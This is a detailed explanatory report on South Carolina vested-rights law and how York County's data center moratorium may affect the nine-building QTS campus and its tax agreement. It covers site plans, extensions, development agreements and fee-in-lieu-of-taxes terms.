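A vested right lasts two years. The landowner can then apply for annual extensions, and the county must grant at least five unless it has adopted an ordinance amendment that prohibits them. York County allows no more than five, so a landowner who files every application on time can keep the right for up to seven years.

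The landowner must apply in writing to the planning commission during the last 60 days of each period, or the right expires automatically. The statute requires an application even in places without local vesting rules, although McCrae and Hotchkiss (2025), in *Local Zoning and Land Development Issues for Industry and Developers*, describe extensions there as automatic. The two lawyers note that most local codes require a timely written request, as York County's does.

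York County's planning commission can also extend a site plan's right to a total of five years if it finds just cause and no harm to the public interest. Unlike the annual extensions, this one is discretionary.

The exception for ordinance amendments gives a council considerable power over older approvals. Hubbard reproduces a provision from the city of Columbia that authorizes no extensions, so every vested site plan there expires after two years. Jasper County interprets the exception broadly, treating a rezoning or a change to the zoning text as an amendment that can prevent an extension. Under that interpretation, new data center standards could end an older project's vested right at its next anniversary, even if they did not mention extensions.

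York County's wording is narrower. The amendment must prohibit approval of "such annual extension applications," which suggests that the council has to address extensions directly. Reports of the moratorium ordinance mention no such provision, so a developer whose right expires during the pause should be able to renew it. The county might argue that an extension is one of the "other" development approvals the pause puts on hold, but the ordinance exempts vested projects, and an extension only continues an existing right.

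The council could end extensions for data centers by passing an ordinance. The first two years would remain protected. A developer partway through a third or fourth year could probably finish that year, because the county had already granted it, but would have no right to another.

The General Assembly has sometimes extended vested rights in development permits for all permit holders. McCrae and Hotchkiss count three such resolutions. The latest, the South Carolina General Assembly's *Joint Resolution to Extend Certain Governmental Approvals Affecting Economic Development* (2023), responded to the economic damage of the COVID-19 pandemic. It suspended the running of vested rights from January 1, 2020, through December 31, 2023, for any approval that was valid at some point in those four years.

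The two-year vesting period for a plan approved in mid-2023 therefore did not start until January 1, 2024. The vested right would still have expired about six months before York County's moratorium unless the owner had renewed it. The Act contains no similar suspension for local moratoriums, so the vesting period continues to run during York County's moratorium.

### Plans built in phases

Developers often plan a large site as a whole but design it in stages. The Act calls the overall plan a phased development plan if it shows the types and density of uses but lacks the detail of a site specific plan. A county may give such a plan a vested right of up to five years, but it can still require a site specific plan for each phase "in accordance with regulations in effect at the time of vesting."

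The effect of that phrase depends on what vests. If a county grants a vested right to an entire phased plan in 2024, the most natural reading is that site plans for later phases fall under the 2024 rules. In York County, the planning commission can grant a vested right only to an individual phase, starting on the day it approves that phase. Phases not yet approved remain exposed to a moratorium and to any new standards that follow.

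Much then depends on whether a drawing of several buildings is a phased plan or a site specific one. Under the Act, a plan detailed enough to be site specific is not a phased plan, even if the owner intends to build them one at a time. A developer with an approved plan showing every building could argue that all of them vested together. The county would look for missing details, such as the size of later buildings or their stormwater ponds, to show that it had approved only the first stage.

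### When spending money creates a right

Section 6-29-1560 protects landowners in places that have no land development rules or never adopted the vesting rules required by the Act. A landowner there has a two-year right to proceed under an approved site specific plan, with the same opportunity for annual extensions. The section then sets out a three-part reliance test:

1. The landowner has obtained, or benefits from, a significant government act that allows a specific project and remains in effect.
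2. The landowner relies on that act in good faith.
3. The landowner takes on significant obligations and expenses while diligently pursuing the project.

The Act lists seven kinds of government action that qualify. The first is accepting contributions from the developer or setting conditions that specify a use as part of a zoning change. The second and third are rezoning land for a specific use and approving a particular density or intensity of use. The fourth is granting a special exception or use permit with conditions, and the fifth is granting a variance. The sixth is approving a preliminary plat, site plan or phased plan, if the developer diligently seeks final approval, and the seventh is final approval of any of these.

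This list is broader in some ways than York County's rules. It includes special exceptions and approvals by a "designated agent," which would cover staff. In York County, a decision of the Board of Zoning Appeals creates no vested right, so a data center developer who won a special exception there would still need an approved site plan.

Under York County's rules, a developer with a final, unconditional site plan has a vested right from the day of approval, even before spending anything on construction. The reliance test in section 1560 requires the developer to show real spending in reliance on a government act that allows the specific project. Money spent on a speculative later phase might therefore not count.

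York County adopted its vesting rules about three weeks before the 2005 deadline, so a developer there cannot easily invoke section 1560. The developer could argue that the county's rules are so much stricter than the Act that the county never adopted what state law required. That argument would be strongest against a rule that denied vested rights to every staff-approved site plan. But a court could more simply disregard that rule and apply the state's vesting date.

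The county may also have its own version of the test. *Comprehensive Plan*, the contents list for the county's planning chapter, includes a section titled "Landowner rights deemed vested." The title resembles the wording of the state provision, under which a landowner's rights are "considered vested" after qualifying acts and spending. If the county section follows section 1560 closely, it would help developers who relied on an earlier approval but lacked a final site plan.

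### How a developer can lose the right

If a project needs a special exception or a variance, its approved site plan confers no vested right until the developer obtains that exception or variance. A data center that comes under the county's draft rules therefore cannot gain a vested right during the moratorium, because the Board cannot grant the special exception it needs.

A county can also revoke a right after notice and a public hearing. It must find either that the landowner made a material misrepresentation or that the project substantially violates the terms of its approval. A developer who described a warehouse but built a data center would risk revocation, while exceeding an approved building height by a few inches probably would not be a substantial violation. In York County, the planning commission makes this decision.

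A council may use an overlay district, which adds requirements to an area's ordinary zoning, to impose new site-plan requirements on a project without ending its vested right. Those requirements may not change the types of use allowed or their density or intensity, including through height limits. For example, the county might be able to require more trees or a screening wall around a vested data center, but it could not require a setback so deep that an approved building no longer fit.

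If a city annexes land with a vested plan, the city council must hold a hearing and decide whether the vested right survives. A company with a vested plan could therefore lose that right by having its land annexed to avoid the moratorium.

### Building permits and development agreements

A building permit remains valid after the vested right that led to it expires, unless there is a public safety reason to revoke it or the building code provides otherwise. The building, fire, plumbing, electrical and mechanical codes in effect when the permit is issued continue to apply to that construction project, so the developer does not have to redesign a half-built data center if the county later adopts a new fire code.

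The permit does not revive an expired site plan or protect an adjacent empty pad. A stormwater approval cannot replace the permit or the site plan. A company whose five-year stormwater approval is still valid may have permission to grade land for a building it no longer has the right to build.

A development agreement can protect a larger project for longer. The South Carolina Legislature's *South Carolina Local Government Development Agreement Act* lets a county and a developer agree on uses, building sizes, public facilities and a construction schedule. The property must contain at least 25 acres of highland, broadly meaning dry ground as opposed to marsh or wetland. The maximum term depends on the acreage:

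| Highland on the property | Longest term |
|---|---|
| 25 to 250 acres | 5 years |
| More than 250 and up to 1,000 acres | 10 years |
| More than 1,000 and up to 2,000 acres | 20 years |
| More than 2,000 acres | Any term the parties choose |

The county must hold at least two public hearings and approve the agreement by ordinance. The developer then has fourteen days to record it in the county's land records. Staff check compliance at least once a year, and the county can change or end the agreement if the developer commits a serious breach and fails to correct it.

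Unless the development agreement provides otherwise, the project falls under the local laws in force on the day the parties sign. The county can apply a later law only after a public hearing and on one of five grounds. For example, it may do so if the parties anticipated the law in the agreement, or if a substantial change in conditions poses a serious threat to public health or safety. Another ground covers laws that are essential to health, safety or welfare and expressly apply to projects with development agreements. A council that wanted to pause such a project could try to write its moratorium to fit this ground, but reports of York County's ordinance mention no such language.

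If a state or federal law enacted after an agreement prevents compliance with it, the parties must modify or suspend the affected terms. A statewide halt on data center permits, such as the one proposed in the General Assembly in February 2026, could therefore stop a project that a county moratorium could not.

### Three buildings and one pause

Suppose a company is developing three data center buildings on an industrial site in unincorporated York County. It has no development agreement, and its approvals carry no conditions.

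The planning commission approved a site plan for Building A on June 10, 2024. The county issued a building permit on May 4, 2026, and work began that month. The company never applied for an extension, so the vested right expired on June 10, 2026. When the moratorium begins on July 13, the company can keep building because the permit did not expire with the vested right. The Vested Rights Act sets no expiration date for the permit, but the permit remains subject to the building code, and such codes commonly cancel permits after about six months without work.

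Building A is still less secure than it would have been with an extension. If the company wants to enlarge it and needs a new site plan, the moratorium blocks that approval. The company also could not use the expired right as a defense if the council later decided to halt permitted projects after publishing the newspaper notice that section 6-1-110 requires.

The commission approved Building B's site plan on February 10, 2025, but the project has no building permit. Its vested right runs to February 10, 2027. If the company applies for a building permit in September 2026, the county must process the application despite the pause. A permit issued before the right expires would protect Building B in the same way as Building A.

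Starting December 12, 2026, the company can apply for an extension if construction is not ready to start. A timely application would extend the right to February 10, 2028, and five successive extensions would keep it in force until February 10, 2032. If the company misses the February 2027 deadline, the right ends about two months before the moratorium is scheduled to end. The county could then issue a building permit only under the rules in effect, which would still include the moratorium.

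Building C appears only on a concept drawing that the company showed county staff in 2024. It has no vested right. The company may have paid for a road and a water main large enough to serve all three buildings, but under the county's rules that spending does not protect Building C. The county cannot accept a site plan for Building C until April 13, 2027, or later if the council extends the pause. If the commission approved a plan under the new standards on October 4, 2027, Building C would gain its own vested right, lasting until October 4, 2029.

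If the site plan approved on February 10, 2025, had shown Building C in as much detail as Building B, the company could claim the same vested right for both buildings, with the same February 2027 deadline.

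## The QTS campus: which of the nine buildings the pause could reach

QTS, owned by the investment firm Blackstone, faces the problem of Buildings A, B and C on a much larger scale. Its campus is off Hands Mill Highway near Lake Wylie. The mailing address is in Rock Hill, but the land is in unincorporated York County, according to the South Carolina Governor's Office's *QTS Data Centers establishing first South Carolina operations in York County* (2023). County zoning therefore applies.

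### From $1 billion to $8 billion

The project became public in June 2023 under the code name Project Cobra. Two QTS affiliates bought about 400 acres for it in three purchases totaling more than $11.2 million, according to Data Center Dynamics' *QTS buys 400 acres in York County, South Carolina*. York County was one of the sellers. WRHI reports the site's size as 391 acres.

In September 2023, the governor's office announced that QTS would invest $1 billion but did not say how many buildings the company planned. By February 2026, QTS (2026) was telling residents to expect nine buildings in three phases and an investment of more than $8 billion.

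The project's growth from $1 billion to $8 billion could matter legally, because an approval protects only the project it describes. The nine buildings average almost $900 million each, so the original $1 billion would have paid for little more than one. The 2023 figure may have covered only a first stage or left out equipment that QTS now counts. But if the county approved plans when QTS was still describing a $1 billion project, those plans might not show nine buildings.

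QTS and WSOC-TV both count nine buildings on the campus. One news report gave 90, which is almost certainly an error. The reporter may have confused the campus count with the company's total of more than 90 data centers operating or under construction in the United States and Europe.

### Which buildings have approvals

QTS's *Data Center Campus*, a page of answers for residents from about May 2026, gives the fullest account of progress. At that point no building was finished or operating. QTS had two under construction and expected to start two more by the end of the year. These four make up the first phase, on about 109 acres, a little over a quarter of the original site. The other five belong to the second and third phases. QTS planned to start building the second phase in early 2027 but was still working out the schedule for all five.

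QTS had raised the first building's frame to full height before the moratorium began, according to CommercialSearch's *QTS Advances $8B Data Center Project*.

Julie Ferrell, the resident who asked the council on June 15 to make the pause cover the later buildings, counted five that had not entered the permit process. Her count matches QTS's. If she is right, the company had at least applied for permits for the other four.

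| Buildings | Progress, according to QTS in spring 2026 | Building permits |
|---|---|---|
| Two in phase one | Under construction | Almost certainly issued |
| Two in phase one | Due to start in 2026 | Probably in process or issued, to judge by Ferrell's count |
| Five in phases two and three | Phase two due to start in early 2027 | Not in process in June 2026, according to Ferrell |

Site plans matter more than permits, because in York County a vested right begins when the planning commission approves a site plan. QTS refers to "approved development plans" that set the campus's buffers and design standards, and it shows residents a site plan for all three phases. It does not say when any approval was granted, which body granted it or whether it came with conditions. The planning commission's minutes and the county's permit files should contain those details, but nobody quoted in the June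 news coverage cited them.

QTS lists several other approvals. The state and the county have both approved its stormwater design, and the state has issued the air permit QTS needed for its diesel generators. The county's water and sewer department has confirmed in writing that it will serve the site. York Electric Cooperative, the local utility, has agreed to supply power for all nine buildings. None of these can replace a site plan, but they help show how much of the campus QTS had designed and paid for.

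### What the county and QTS have said

On June 15, after Ferrell had spoken, Councilman William "Bump" Roddey asked whether he was right that the pause would not apply to "the existing QTS." Laura Dover, whom WSOC-TV identified as the deputy county attorney, replied that the question was difficult to answer. WRHI reported that county lawyers offered no opinion in open session on how the ordinance would affect QTS's approvals.

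People were dividing the campus in different ways, which was part of the difficulty. Roddey spoke of "the existing approval we already have," as if the county had approved the whole campus at once. Ferrell separated the buildings by whether they had entered the permit process. State law differs from both. It can protect a building before anyone applies for its permit, but only if an approved plan describes that building.

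The council could not have settled the matter by naming the five buildings in the ordinance, because a county cannot override a vested right. Christi Cox, the council's chair, made a similar point in April when she reminded residents that members must work within statutory and constitutional limits, according to WRHI's *York County Council Honors Late County Attorney, Wrestles With Data Center Concerns* (2026).

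On June 16, a county spokesperson told WSOC-TV that the moratorium would apply to all projects "except those which have established vested rights." This was correct but left open which buildings had those rights, which was the point in dispute. The word "projects" was also ambiguous, since it could refer to the whole campus. Under state law, a vested right protects development under a particular approved plan, so a right in the first building would not by itself exempt the other eight, even if the campus were considered one project.

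Shawn Donahue, who lives near the site and welcomed the pause, told the station that neighbors wanted clarification "because we'd like to deal with facts."

QTS did not provide it. In a statement the same day, the company said it was continuing to advance the campus "in accordance with applicable local requirements" and planned to develop it in phases. It did not claim a vested right in all nine buildings, but that proves little, because the ordinance was still two votes from adoption and QTS had good reason to avoid a public fight with the council.

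WRHI's report of the June 29 meeting does not include the details the county had promised, although the council went into closed session that night for legal advice on general litigation matters. When the council adopted the ordinance on July 13, Hyslip described it as covering "new data centers." That phrase could include or exclude an unbuilt building on a partly built campus.

WSOC-TV returned to the subject in short reports on September 24 and October 5. Neither mentions a county decision about the later buildings.

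### One approval for the whole campus

QTS would be in the best position if the planning commission had approved a single site plan for the campus. The county would then have to process permits for all nine buildings during the pause, provided that the plan described them in enough detail and met the county's other vesting requirements, and that QTS had kept its vested right from expiring.

Some of the company's statements support this. QTS calls the nine-building, $8 billion campus "currently approved" and says only development beyond it would need separate review. The company's stormwater design includes permanent basins throughout the campus, so its engineers have probably worked out drainage for more than the first four buildings.

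But QTS might be using "approved" to refer to its tax agreement, which the council approved in September 2023, or to the site's Industrial Development zoning, which used to allow data centers by right. Neither creates a vested right in a building. The drawing that QTS shows residents could be the plan the commission approved or a concept plan that no one at the county ever voted on.

Statements about building height are just as hard to interpret. Chris Thompson, a resident of York, told the council in April that the county had approved QTS buildings up to 80 feet tall, twice the height of the ones she had seen at the company's campus in Fayetteville, Georgia. A council member defended allowing 80-foot data centers, arguing that taller buildings take up less ground and may be quieter at ground level. The member seems to have meant a general height limit, which does not approve any particular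 building.

A vested right lasts only two years without an extension, so the date of approval matters as much as the contents of the plan. If the commission approved the campus in late 2023, soon after the state announced it, the right would have expired around the beginning of 2026, even with the state's pandemic-era suspension. Only a plan approved after July 13, 2024, would still have been in its first two years when the moratorium began.

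QTS could have kept an older right from expiring by applying for annual extensions, which the county had to grant. With $8 billion at stake, QTS presumably watches its deadlines, but in the statements WSOC-TV and WRHI reported, neither QTS nor the county said whether the company had applied. It may need to file an application soon. If the commission approved the plan before March 2025 and construction of the second phase starts on March 1, 2027, QTS would need at least one extension to keep its right until that day.

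### A separate plan for each phase

The county's rules better fit a different account, in which the campus is approved in stages. The planning commission grants a vested right to one phase at a time. QTS has divided its campus into three phases and gives the first its own acreage, as a developer normally would to prepare for that kind of approval.

On this reading, the four buildings in phase one, including the two that QTS had not started in the spring, have a vested right if they all appear on that phase's approved site plan. The five later buildings would have no protection until the commission approved plans for their phases. If it had not done so by July 13, 2026, the pause applies to them.

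This produces the same result as Ferrell's request, but for a different reason. She relied on the five buildings not having entered the permit process. A rule that protected only buildings with permits would conflict with the Vested Rights Act, which requires a county to set the vesting date before it issues a building permit. For example, if the commission approved the second phase in June 2026, some of the five buildings might already be protected from the pause even without permit applications.

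The third and fourth buildings have received much less attention than the other five, but their status may depend more on dates. If the phase-one vested right expired before QTS obtained permits for them, the pause could reach seven buildings. It would still not reach the two already under construction, because a building permit remains valid after the vested right it was based on expires.

If the second phase has no approved plans, the moratorium would delay it. The county cannot accept a site plan until April 13, 2027, and staff or the planning commission then have up to sixty days to decide. Even if QTS submitted a complete plan that day, the county could take until June 12. A three-month extension of the moratorium would move that deadline to September 11.

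QTS would probably need a special exception as well, because the Tega Cay Sun reported that the council's stricter rules apply to development plans submitted after February 6, 2026. The Board of Zoning Appeals cannot grant one during the pause, so its public hearing would add to the wait and rule out a start in early 2027.

The third phase has no announced starting date, so a pause of nine months or even a year might not delay it. The standards that follow the pause could affect it much more. Steve Penland, whose farm borders the campus on two sides, asked the council in April for a 200-foot strip of vegetation, a 12-foot berm and a 500-foot setback measured from the berm. He wanted the distances to apply along every property line, including those next to farmland.

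If the original 391 acres formed a perfect square, Penland's proposal would leave roughly 170 acres for buildings, before subtracting the width of the berm. The council has not adopted his figures, and the site will not be a perfect square. Still, the calculation shows how a setback could leave QTS without room for a building, which a nine-month delay would not do.

Noise standards could also affect the project. Stacy Armstrong, who lives about 350 feet from the site, used a records request to obtain a noise study by the engineering firm Arup. She told the council that it covered only the chillers, which cool the buildings, and not the generators. She said the chillers met the limit only because the study assumed that solid walls would replace louvered ones, which have slats that let air through. QTS says it designs its data centers to stay within permitted noise levels and uses sound barriers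 and equipment enclosures where needed.

If the five later buildings have no vested right, the county could require them to meet a stricter noise standard, including for their generators, before approving them. Residents could then gain quieter buildings as well as a few months' delay. To apply the standard to a vested building, the county would have to argue that it was a general health and safety law.

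### Protection through spending

Even if QTS has no site plan for the later phases and no current vested right in them, it may have spent heavily on roads, drainage and power lines for all nine buildings. In that case, it could argue that the reliance test in the Vested Rights Act prevents the county from stopping the project halfway.

The power agreement would be useful evidence. QTS says that it pays in advance for the electrical infrastructure the campus needs, and that the utility refunds the payment if the campus reaches a minimum level of power use. The county could argue that a refundable payment is not much of a loss, but the state's test counts obligations as well as expenses, and QTS may need the later buildings to reach the minimum. The company does not disclose the size of the payment or how much of the equipment serves only those buildings.

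QTS would have a harder time identifying the government act it relied on. The company chose the site partly because the land was already zoned industrial, so it probably cannot point to a rezoning for its project. The state law lists seven kinds of act, and neither a tax agreement nor a state air permit is among them. QTS would have to show that the county had approved the density of the nine-building campus, or at least a preliminary or phased plan for it. An argument based on spending therefore depends on the same planning files as the other two arguments.

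Money that QTS spent on the later phases before February 2026 would be better evidence of good faith than money it spent after the council began tightening its rules. A court might look even less favorably on a rush of spending between the first vote in June and the final vote in July.

QTS might not be able to use the state test, because York County has its own vesting rules. Unless those rules include a similar test, spending is the weakest of the three grounds for protecting the five buildings.

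Rights in York County seem most likely to vest phase by phase, which would protect the four buildings in phase one if their approval is current. Whether the pause could reach the other five depends on what the commission had approved for phases two and three by July 13. QTS describes the whole campus as "currently approved," which is a reason to take its claim seriously, but the company would need to produce the approval.

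### Construction since July

The pause did not stop all work at the site. On September 24, more than two months after the council's final vote, WSOC-TV's *Data center drives Lake Wylie property values up 123%* (2026) still described the campus as under construction. The station did not say how many buildings were under way, so it is unclear from the report whether QTS had started the third and fourth.

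QTS could start those two during the moratorium even if the county does not consider the whole campus vested. The county might have issued their permits before July 13, or decided that only phase one was protected. An application for a phase two building would be much better evidence of the county's position, because the county would have to process it or put it on hold. If QTS keeps to its schedule, it will need phase two permits while the pause is still in force.

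A refusal could end up in court, as one did in Gaffney, especially if the county extends the moratorium, which WSOC-TV reported in October was likely. QTS could also decide that waiting is cheaper than suing, particularly if it still has work to do on the first four buildings.

The moratorium does not relieve neighbors of ordinary construction noise from protected buildings. Ken Sichi, a firefighter and paramedic who works 24-hour shifts, told the council in April that jackhammers, truck brakes and rock grinders kept him from resting at home. He said Easter was the first day he had heard nothing.

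### The land QTS bought later

QTS acquired nearly 400 acres in 2023 and has since bought more land. At the April 6 meeting, resident Tammy Norett said the recent purchase was about 400 acres. CommercialSearch describes the industrial-zoned area around the campus as nearly 800 acres, roughly the total of the two purchases.

The nine buildings and the $8 billion do not include development on the additional land. QTS says it bought the land to allow for future growth and has no immediate plans for it. It also says any expansion would need separate review and approvals and involve further investment.

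The legal position is much simpler for the new land than for the five unbuilt buildings, because QTS has not decided what to build there and can hardly claim that the county has approved a plan for it. An approved site plan for the original campus would not help, because the vested right attaches to the property the plan describes. If QTS moved one of its nine buildings onto the new land, it would probably need a new approval for that building.

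It may be harder to tell whether the pause covers a smaller change, such as a substation or construction yard on the new land to serve buildings that are already vested. The county could treat this as a new approval for a data center and refuse to consider it during the pause. QTS would reply that the refusal was delaying its approved buildings. That argument would be stronger if the original plan could not work without the addition than if the addition were merely convenient.

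Norett asked the council to apply its pending standards to any proposal for the new land. She also wanted a decommissioning bond, money that QTS would set aside to restore the land if a data center closed. The Tega Cay Sun's account of the February rules suggests that the standards would apply, since QTS had no plans to submit before the cutoff. QTS says it would remain responsible for a closed site and follow state and local requirements for restoring or reusing it, but that promise gives the county less security than a bond.

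The pause itself may do QTS little harm on this land, because the company can survey the property and prepare designs in the meantime and has not announced a construction date.

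## What the county had already promised QTS

Before the moratorium, York County had sold land to QTS, accepted a state grant to help prepare the site, and agreed to charge a reduced fee in place of property taxes on the campus. These commitments were separate from any land-use approvals.

### Project Cobra

In 2022 the county council considered a proposal called Project Cobra to sell 173 acres of county land on Hands Mill Highway for $4.3 million, Data Center Dynamics reported. In June 2023 the council discussed a tax agreement, also under the name Project Cobra, for an unidentified company that wanted to build a data center. Officials expected nearly $1 billion in investment and about 12 full-time jobs over eight years. They said the size of the investment qualified the company for tax incentives despite the few jobs, according to WSOC-TV's *Economic development project slated to bring $1B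 to York County*.

Property records soon linked the project to QTS. QTS also bought land for the campus from a private company, Catawba River Investments. The council was still considering the tax agreement when Data Center Dynamics named QTS as the buyer, and it approved the agreement that September.

If the county received the price proposed in 2022, it got about $25,000 an acre, while QTS paid about $30,000 an acre for the rest of the site. Some of the county's land may have been harder to build on, so the lower price doesn't prove the county sold too cheaply.

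A residents' petition from January 2026, *Stop the QTS data center in York County, SC*, claims the county secretly sold QTS more than 400 acres in November 2022, but the county's parcel appears to have been less than half that size. November 2022 may be when the council agreed to sell, since QTS completed its purchases in 2023.

South Carolina's Coordinating Council for Economic Development awarded York County $200,000 toward site preparation, the Governor's Office announced in September 2023. The award equaled 0.02% of the investment QTS was then promising. The announcement includes no conditions about zoning or permits.

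### How the tax agreement works

QTS has a fee-in-lieu-of-taxes agreement, or FILOT, under which a company pays a negotiated fee instead of ordinary property tax. To calculate the ordinary tax, the county multiplies the property's value by an assessment ratio and then by the local tax rate, called the millage. A FILOT usually lowers the ratio. It can also fix the millage for the whole term and keep the taxable value of buildings constant.

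The South Carolina Department of Revenue's *Negotiated Fees in Lieu of Property Taxes and Comparison Chart* (2025) gives an example of a company that buys $100 million of equipment, worth $89 million after depreciation. The example compares the standard 10.5% ratio with 6%, the lowest available to most projects. The last column adds the 4% ratio, which very large investments can qualify for.

| | Standard tax | Fee at 6% | Fee at 4% |
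|---|---|---|---|
| Value after depreciation | $89,000,000 | $89,000,000 | $89,000,000 |
| Assessed value | $9,345,000 | $5,340,000 | $3,560,000 |
| Annual payment at a millage of 0.250 | $2,336,250 | $1,335,000 | $890,000 |
| Annual saving | None | $1,001,250 | $1,446,250 |

The 10.5% ratio applies to all of a manufacturer's property, but only to equipment and similar movable property for other businesses. Their land and buildings are already assessed at 6%, so a data center company would probably save most on its generators, cooling equipment and any servers it owns.

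Neither the county's reported statements nor QTS's page for residents gives the ratio QTS received, the length of the agreement or its minimum investment. A single company investing at least $400 million can qualify for a 4% ratio, so QTS was eligible even when it planned to spend only $1 billion. WRHI reported that in June 2026 the council gave initial approval to a 4% ratio and a 40-year term for Octapharma's $1.5 billion project.

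QTS's own estimate of its payments also suggests a 4% ratio. The company expects to pay about $7 million a year for every $1 billion it invests. On the state's example figures, $1 billion of equipment would bring in $8.9 million a year at 4% and $13.4 million at 6%. But a 6% ratio is still possible, because York County's millage may differ from the example, equipment loses value as it ages, and the county can give a company credits against its fee to help pay for infrastructure.

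State law offers three kinds of FILOT. QTS probably has the "simplified" kind, because the other two require the company to transfer its property to the county and lease it back. To grant a simplified fee, a council first identifies the project and passes a resolution committing the county to enter into a fee agreement. It then approves the agreement by ordinance. The company must file a copy with the Department of Revenue and the county auditor and assessor within 30 days of signing, so officials should be able to produce the exact terms.

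### The revenue figures and the dispute over secrecy

QTS estimates that the campus would bring in $7 million a year for every $1 billion invested, with about $5 million going to the Clover School District and $2 million to the wider community. If that estimate held for the full $8 billion, the total would be about $56 million a year, including $40 million for the schools. The money would arrive gradually as buildings opened.

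QTS says the project has already raised assessed property values. In September WSOC-TV, citing the Rock Hill Herald, reported a 123% increase in values nearby. The WSOC-TV report did not give the period, so the figure is little help in estimating tax revenue.

At the council's June 15 meeting, several residents asked how much the county expected to collect. Chris Thompson said she had sent the council questions six months earlier and received no reply. "No one goes into a business deal without having a number," she said. County Manager Josh Edwards responded that staff had the revenue projections and that they were public. He also said that counties across the state routinely use code names when recruiting businesses. WRHI's report of his remarks does not include the projected revenue.

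Thompson and Edwards could both be right, since a document can be open to the public without anyone sending it to a resident who asks. But her complaint has some basis in state law. Before granting a simplified fee, a council must find that the project's benefits exceed its costs and include that finding in the ordinance. Councils can't make that comparison responsibly without at least a rough revenue estimate, so York County should have had one in 2023. An estimate for a $1 billion project would now be badly out of date.

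Residents also need to know how much tax the county is giving up. Good Jobs First, a Washington group that tracks business subsidies, argues that national accounting standards require state and local governments to report revenue lost to tax abatements. In an April 2026 study, the group counted South Carolina among 14 states that don't disclose how much they lose to data center tax breaks, according to the Tega Cay Sun's *South Carolina Fails To Disclose Data Center Tax Breaks* (2026). The state's revenue department said even a total could reveal confidential tax information because so few companies are involved.

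After correcting an error in the state's data, News From The States (2026) reported that same month that state sales tax exemptions on equipment and electricity had saved data centers a total of about $828,000 the previous year. An attempt in the state Senate to block them failed. The exemptions are separate from the county's agreement with QTS, which covers property tax and could be worth far more.

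### Why the agreement is not permission to build

The Vested Rights Act does not include tax agreements or land sales among the government acts that can support a developer's right to build. This makes sense because a council approving a FILOT considers public benefits and costs, not where a building will stand or how loud its generators will be.

York County's council has treated tax agreements and permits as separate decisions. When it approved a tax break for the solar manufacturer Silfab, neighbors wanted it to wait for a state report on air and water quality. Councilman William "Bump" Roddey told them not to expect the board "to hold up a fee in lieu" over what the state had yet to determine, according to the Charlotte television station WCNC. If a tax agreement doesn't have to wait for permits, a company can't treat the agreement as a substitute for them.

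The land sale doesn't replace a permit either. A buyer takes land subject to zoning, even when the seller is the government that writes it. QTS would have a better argument if the sale contract or deed promised that the county would allow a data center. Published accounts of the sale and the tax agreement don't mention such a promise or any duty on the county to support permit applications.

Even a general promise of cooperation might not help QTS much, because American courts usually require clear wording before they find that a contract gives up a government's power to regulate. A clause requiring staff to help with applications, for example, would probably not require the county to approve one that the moratorium put on hold.

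### What the promises could still support

If QTS had a qualifying approval for the later buildings, the tax agreement and land sale would help it prove that it spent money in good faith. Both show that the county knew the company was buying land for a data center.

The sale and the agreement could help QTS more in a takings case, where the owner's reasonable expectations count. Few owners can show that the government sold them the land for the use it later stopped. Still, the county could point out that its officials discussed a $1 billion project in 2023, so the sale and the agreement are weaker evidence that QTS could expect to build nine buildings.

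A contract claim would need a broken promise. Charging QTS full property tax while the company was meeting its obligations would be a clear breach. Delaying a site plan is different, because the lower fee would still apply to any building QTS finished in time. QTS's best contract argument might be a defense against back taxes. If the county's delay caused the company to miss a deadline, QTS could argue that the county had no right to collect them.

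### What a long stop could cost

The moratorium's effect on the tax agreement depends on several deadlines. The dates below assume that QTS has a simplified fee, signed the agreement in 2023, put its first property into service in 2026 and uses a calendar tax year.

| | Ordinary simplified fee | Simplified fee for very large investments |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum investment under state law | $2.5 million | $400 million, or $150 million with 125 new jobs |
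| First property in service by | End of 2026 | End of 2026 |
| Minimum investment complete by | End of 2031 | End of 2034 |
| Latest finish with a full extension | End of 2036 | End of 2039 |

The moratorium has little to do with the first deadline, at the end of the year, because it should not stop work on the two buildings already under construction. If neither those buildings nor any other property covered by the agreement were in service by then, QTS could not easily blame the moratorium.

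The later deadlines leave plenty of room for a nine-month delay, or even a two-year one. The council can also pass a resolution to extend the deadline for finishing the project, though not the deadline for making the minimum investment. QTS would probably meet that minimum without the five later buildings. At the campus's average cost per building, the two under construction would come to almost $1.8 billion, more than the entire project QTS announced in 2023.

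If a company misses the state minimum, the agreement ends and the company owes the difference between the fees it paid and the ordinary tax, going back to the start. The same applies if it misses a higher investment or jobs target written into the agreement. But the agreement can let a company that misses the higher target keep a reduced fee if it still meets the state minimum. A company that had qualified for 4% might then have to pay at 6%.

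QTS could therefore lose more from strict new standards than from the pause. A building that opens after the investment period is subject to ordinary property tax. The county would collect more from that building, unless QTS decided not to build it because of the higher tax.

A delay would mainly postpone the county's revenue. The five later buildings account for about $4.4 billion of the planned investment if all nine cost the same. At QTS's rate, they would eventually bring in about $31 million a year. Opening them nine months late would therefore postpone about $23 million, including roughly $17 million for the Clover schools. The county would lose all the revenue from these buildings only if QTS abandoned them.

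### Keeping faith and looking again

When the state announced the project, the council's chair, Christi Cox, said it would "significantly boost public school funding and broaden our tax base." QTS relied on that understanding when it bought the land and started building. Other companies considering a 40-year tax agreement with York County will want to know that a later council will honor it.

The county has also held developers to their agreements. After plans for a Carolina Panthers headquarters in Rock Hill collapsed in 2022, the county sued the team owner's development companies and recovered $21 million, according to Charlotte Stories' *York County Considering $65 Million Grant For Secret $1.5 Billion Biopharm Project*.

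The same article, which is sharply critical of the county, accuses local officials of using code names to shield major deals from scrutiny. The name Project Cobra hid the company's identity, but by June 2023 anyone following the council could learn that it was considering a tax break for a $1 billion data center with 12 jobs. Without the company's name, residents could not look up its record elsewhere, and people living near Hands Mill Highway could not know for certain that the tax proposal concerned land beside them.

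The change in the project's size is a stronger reason for a second look, because the council's review of the original plan may not have covered the costs and benefits of the current one. The planned investment is now eight times larger. QTS also raised its jobs estimate to 200 in February 2026, then put its own permanent staff at about 100, not counting tenants' employees.

The council cannot lower QTS's discount by reviewing the agreement again, because state law bars the parties from changing the assessment ratio or the millage terms once they sign. But QTS may need the council's consent for other things, such as more time to finish the campus, a transfer of the agreement to another company, or a reduced fee for tenants that install their own servers. It would probably also need a new or amended agreement to get a lower fee on the land it bought later. The council could ask for updated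 revenue figures or better noise controls before agreeing to any of these.

That approach would keep the county's existing promise while letting the county bargain over new ones. QTS might even accept it more readily than it would have in 2023. The Sumter Item's *Facing pushback on data centers, tech giants are promising hosts more money* (2026) reports that by October 2026, technology companies facing local opposition were promising to take fewer tax breaks, keep fewer secrets or give host communities more money.

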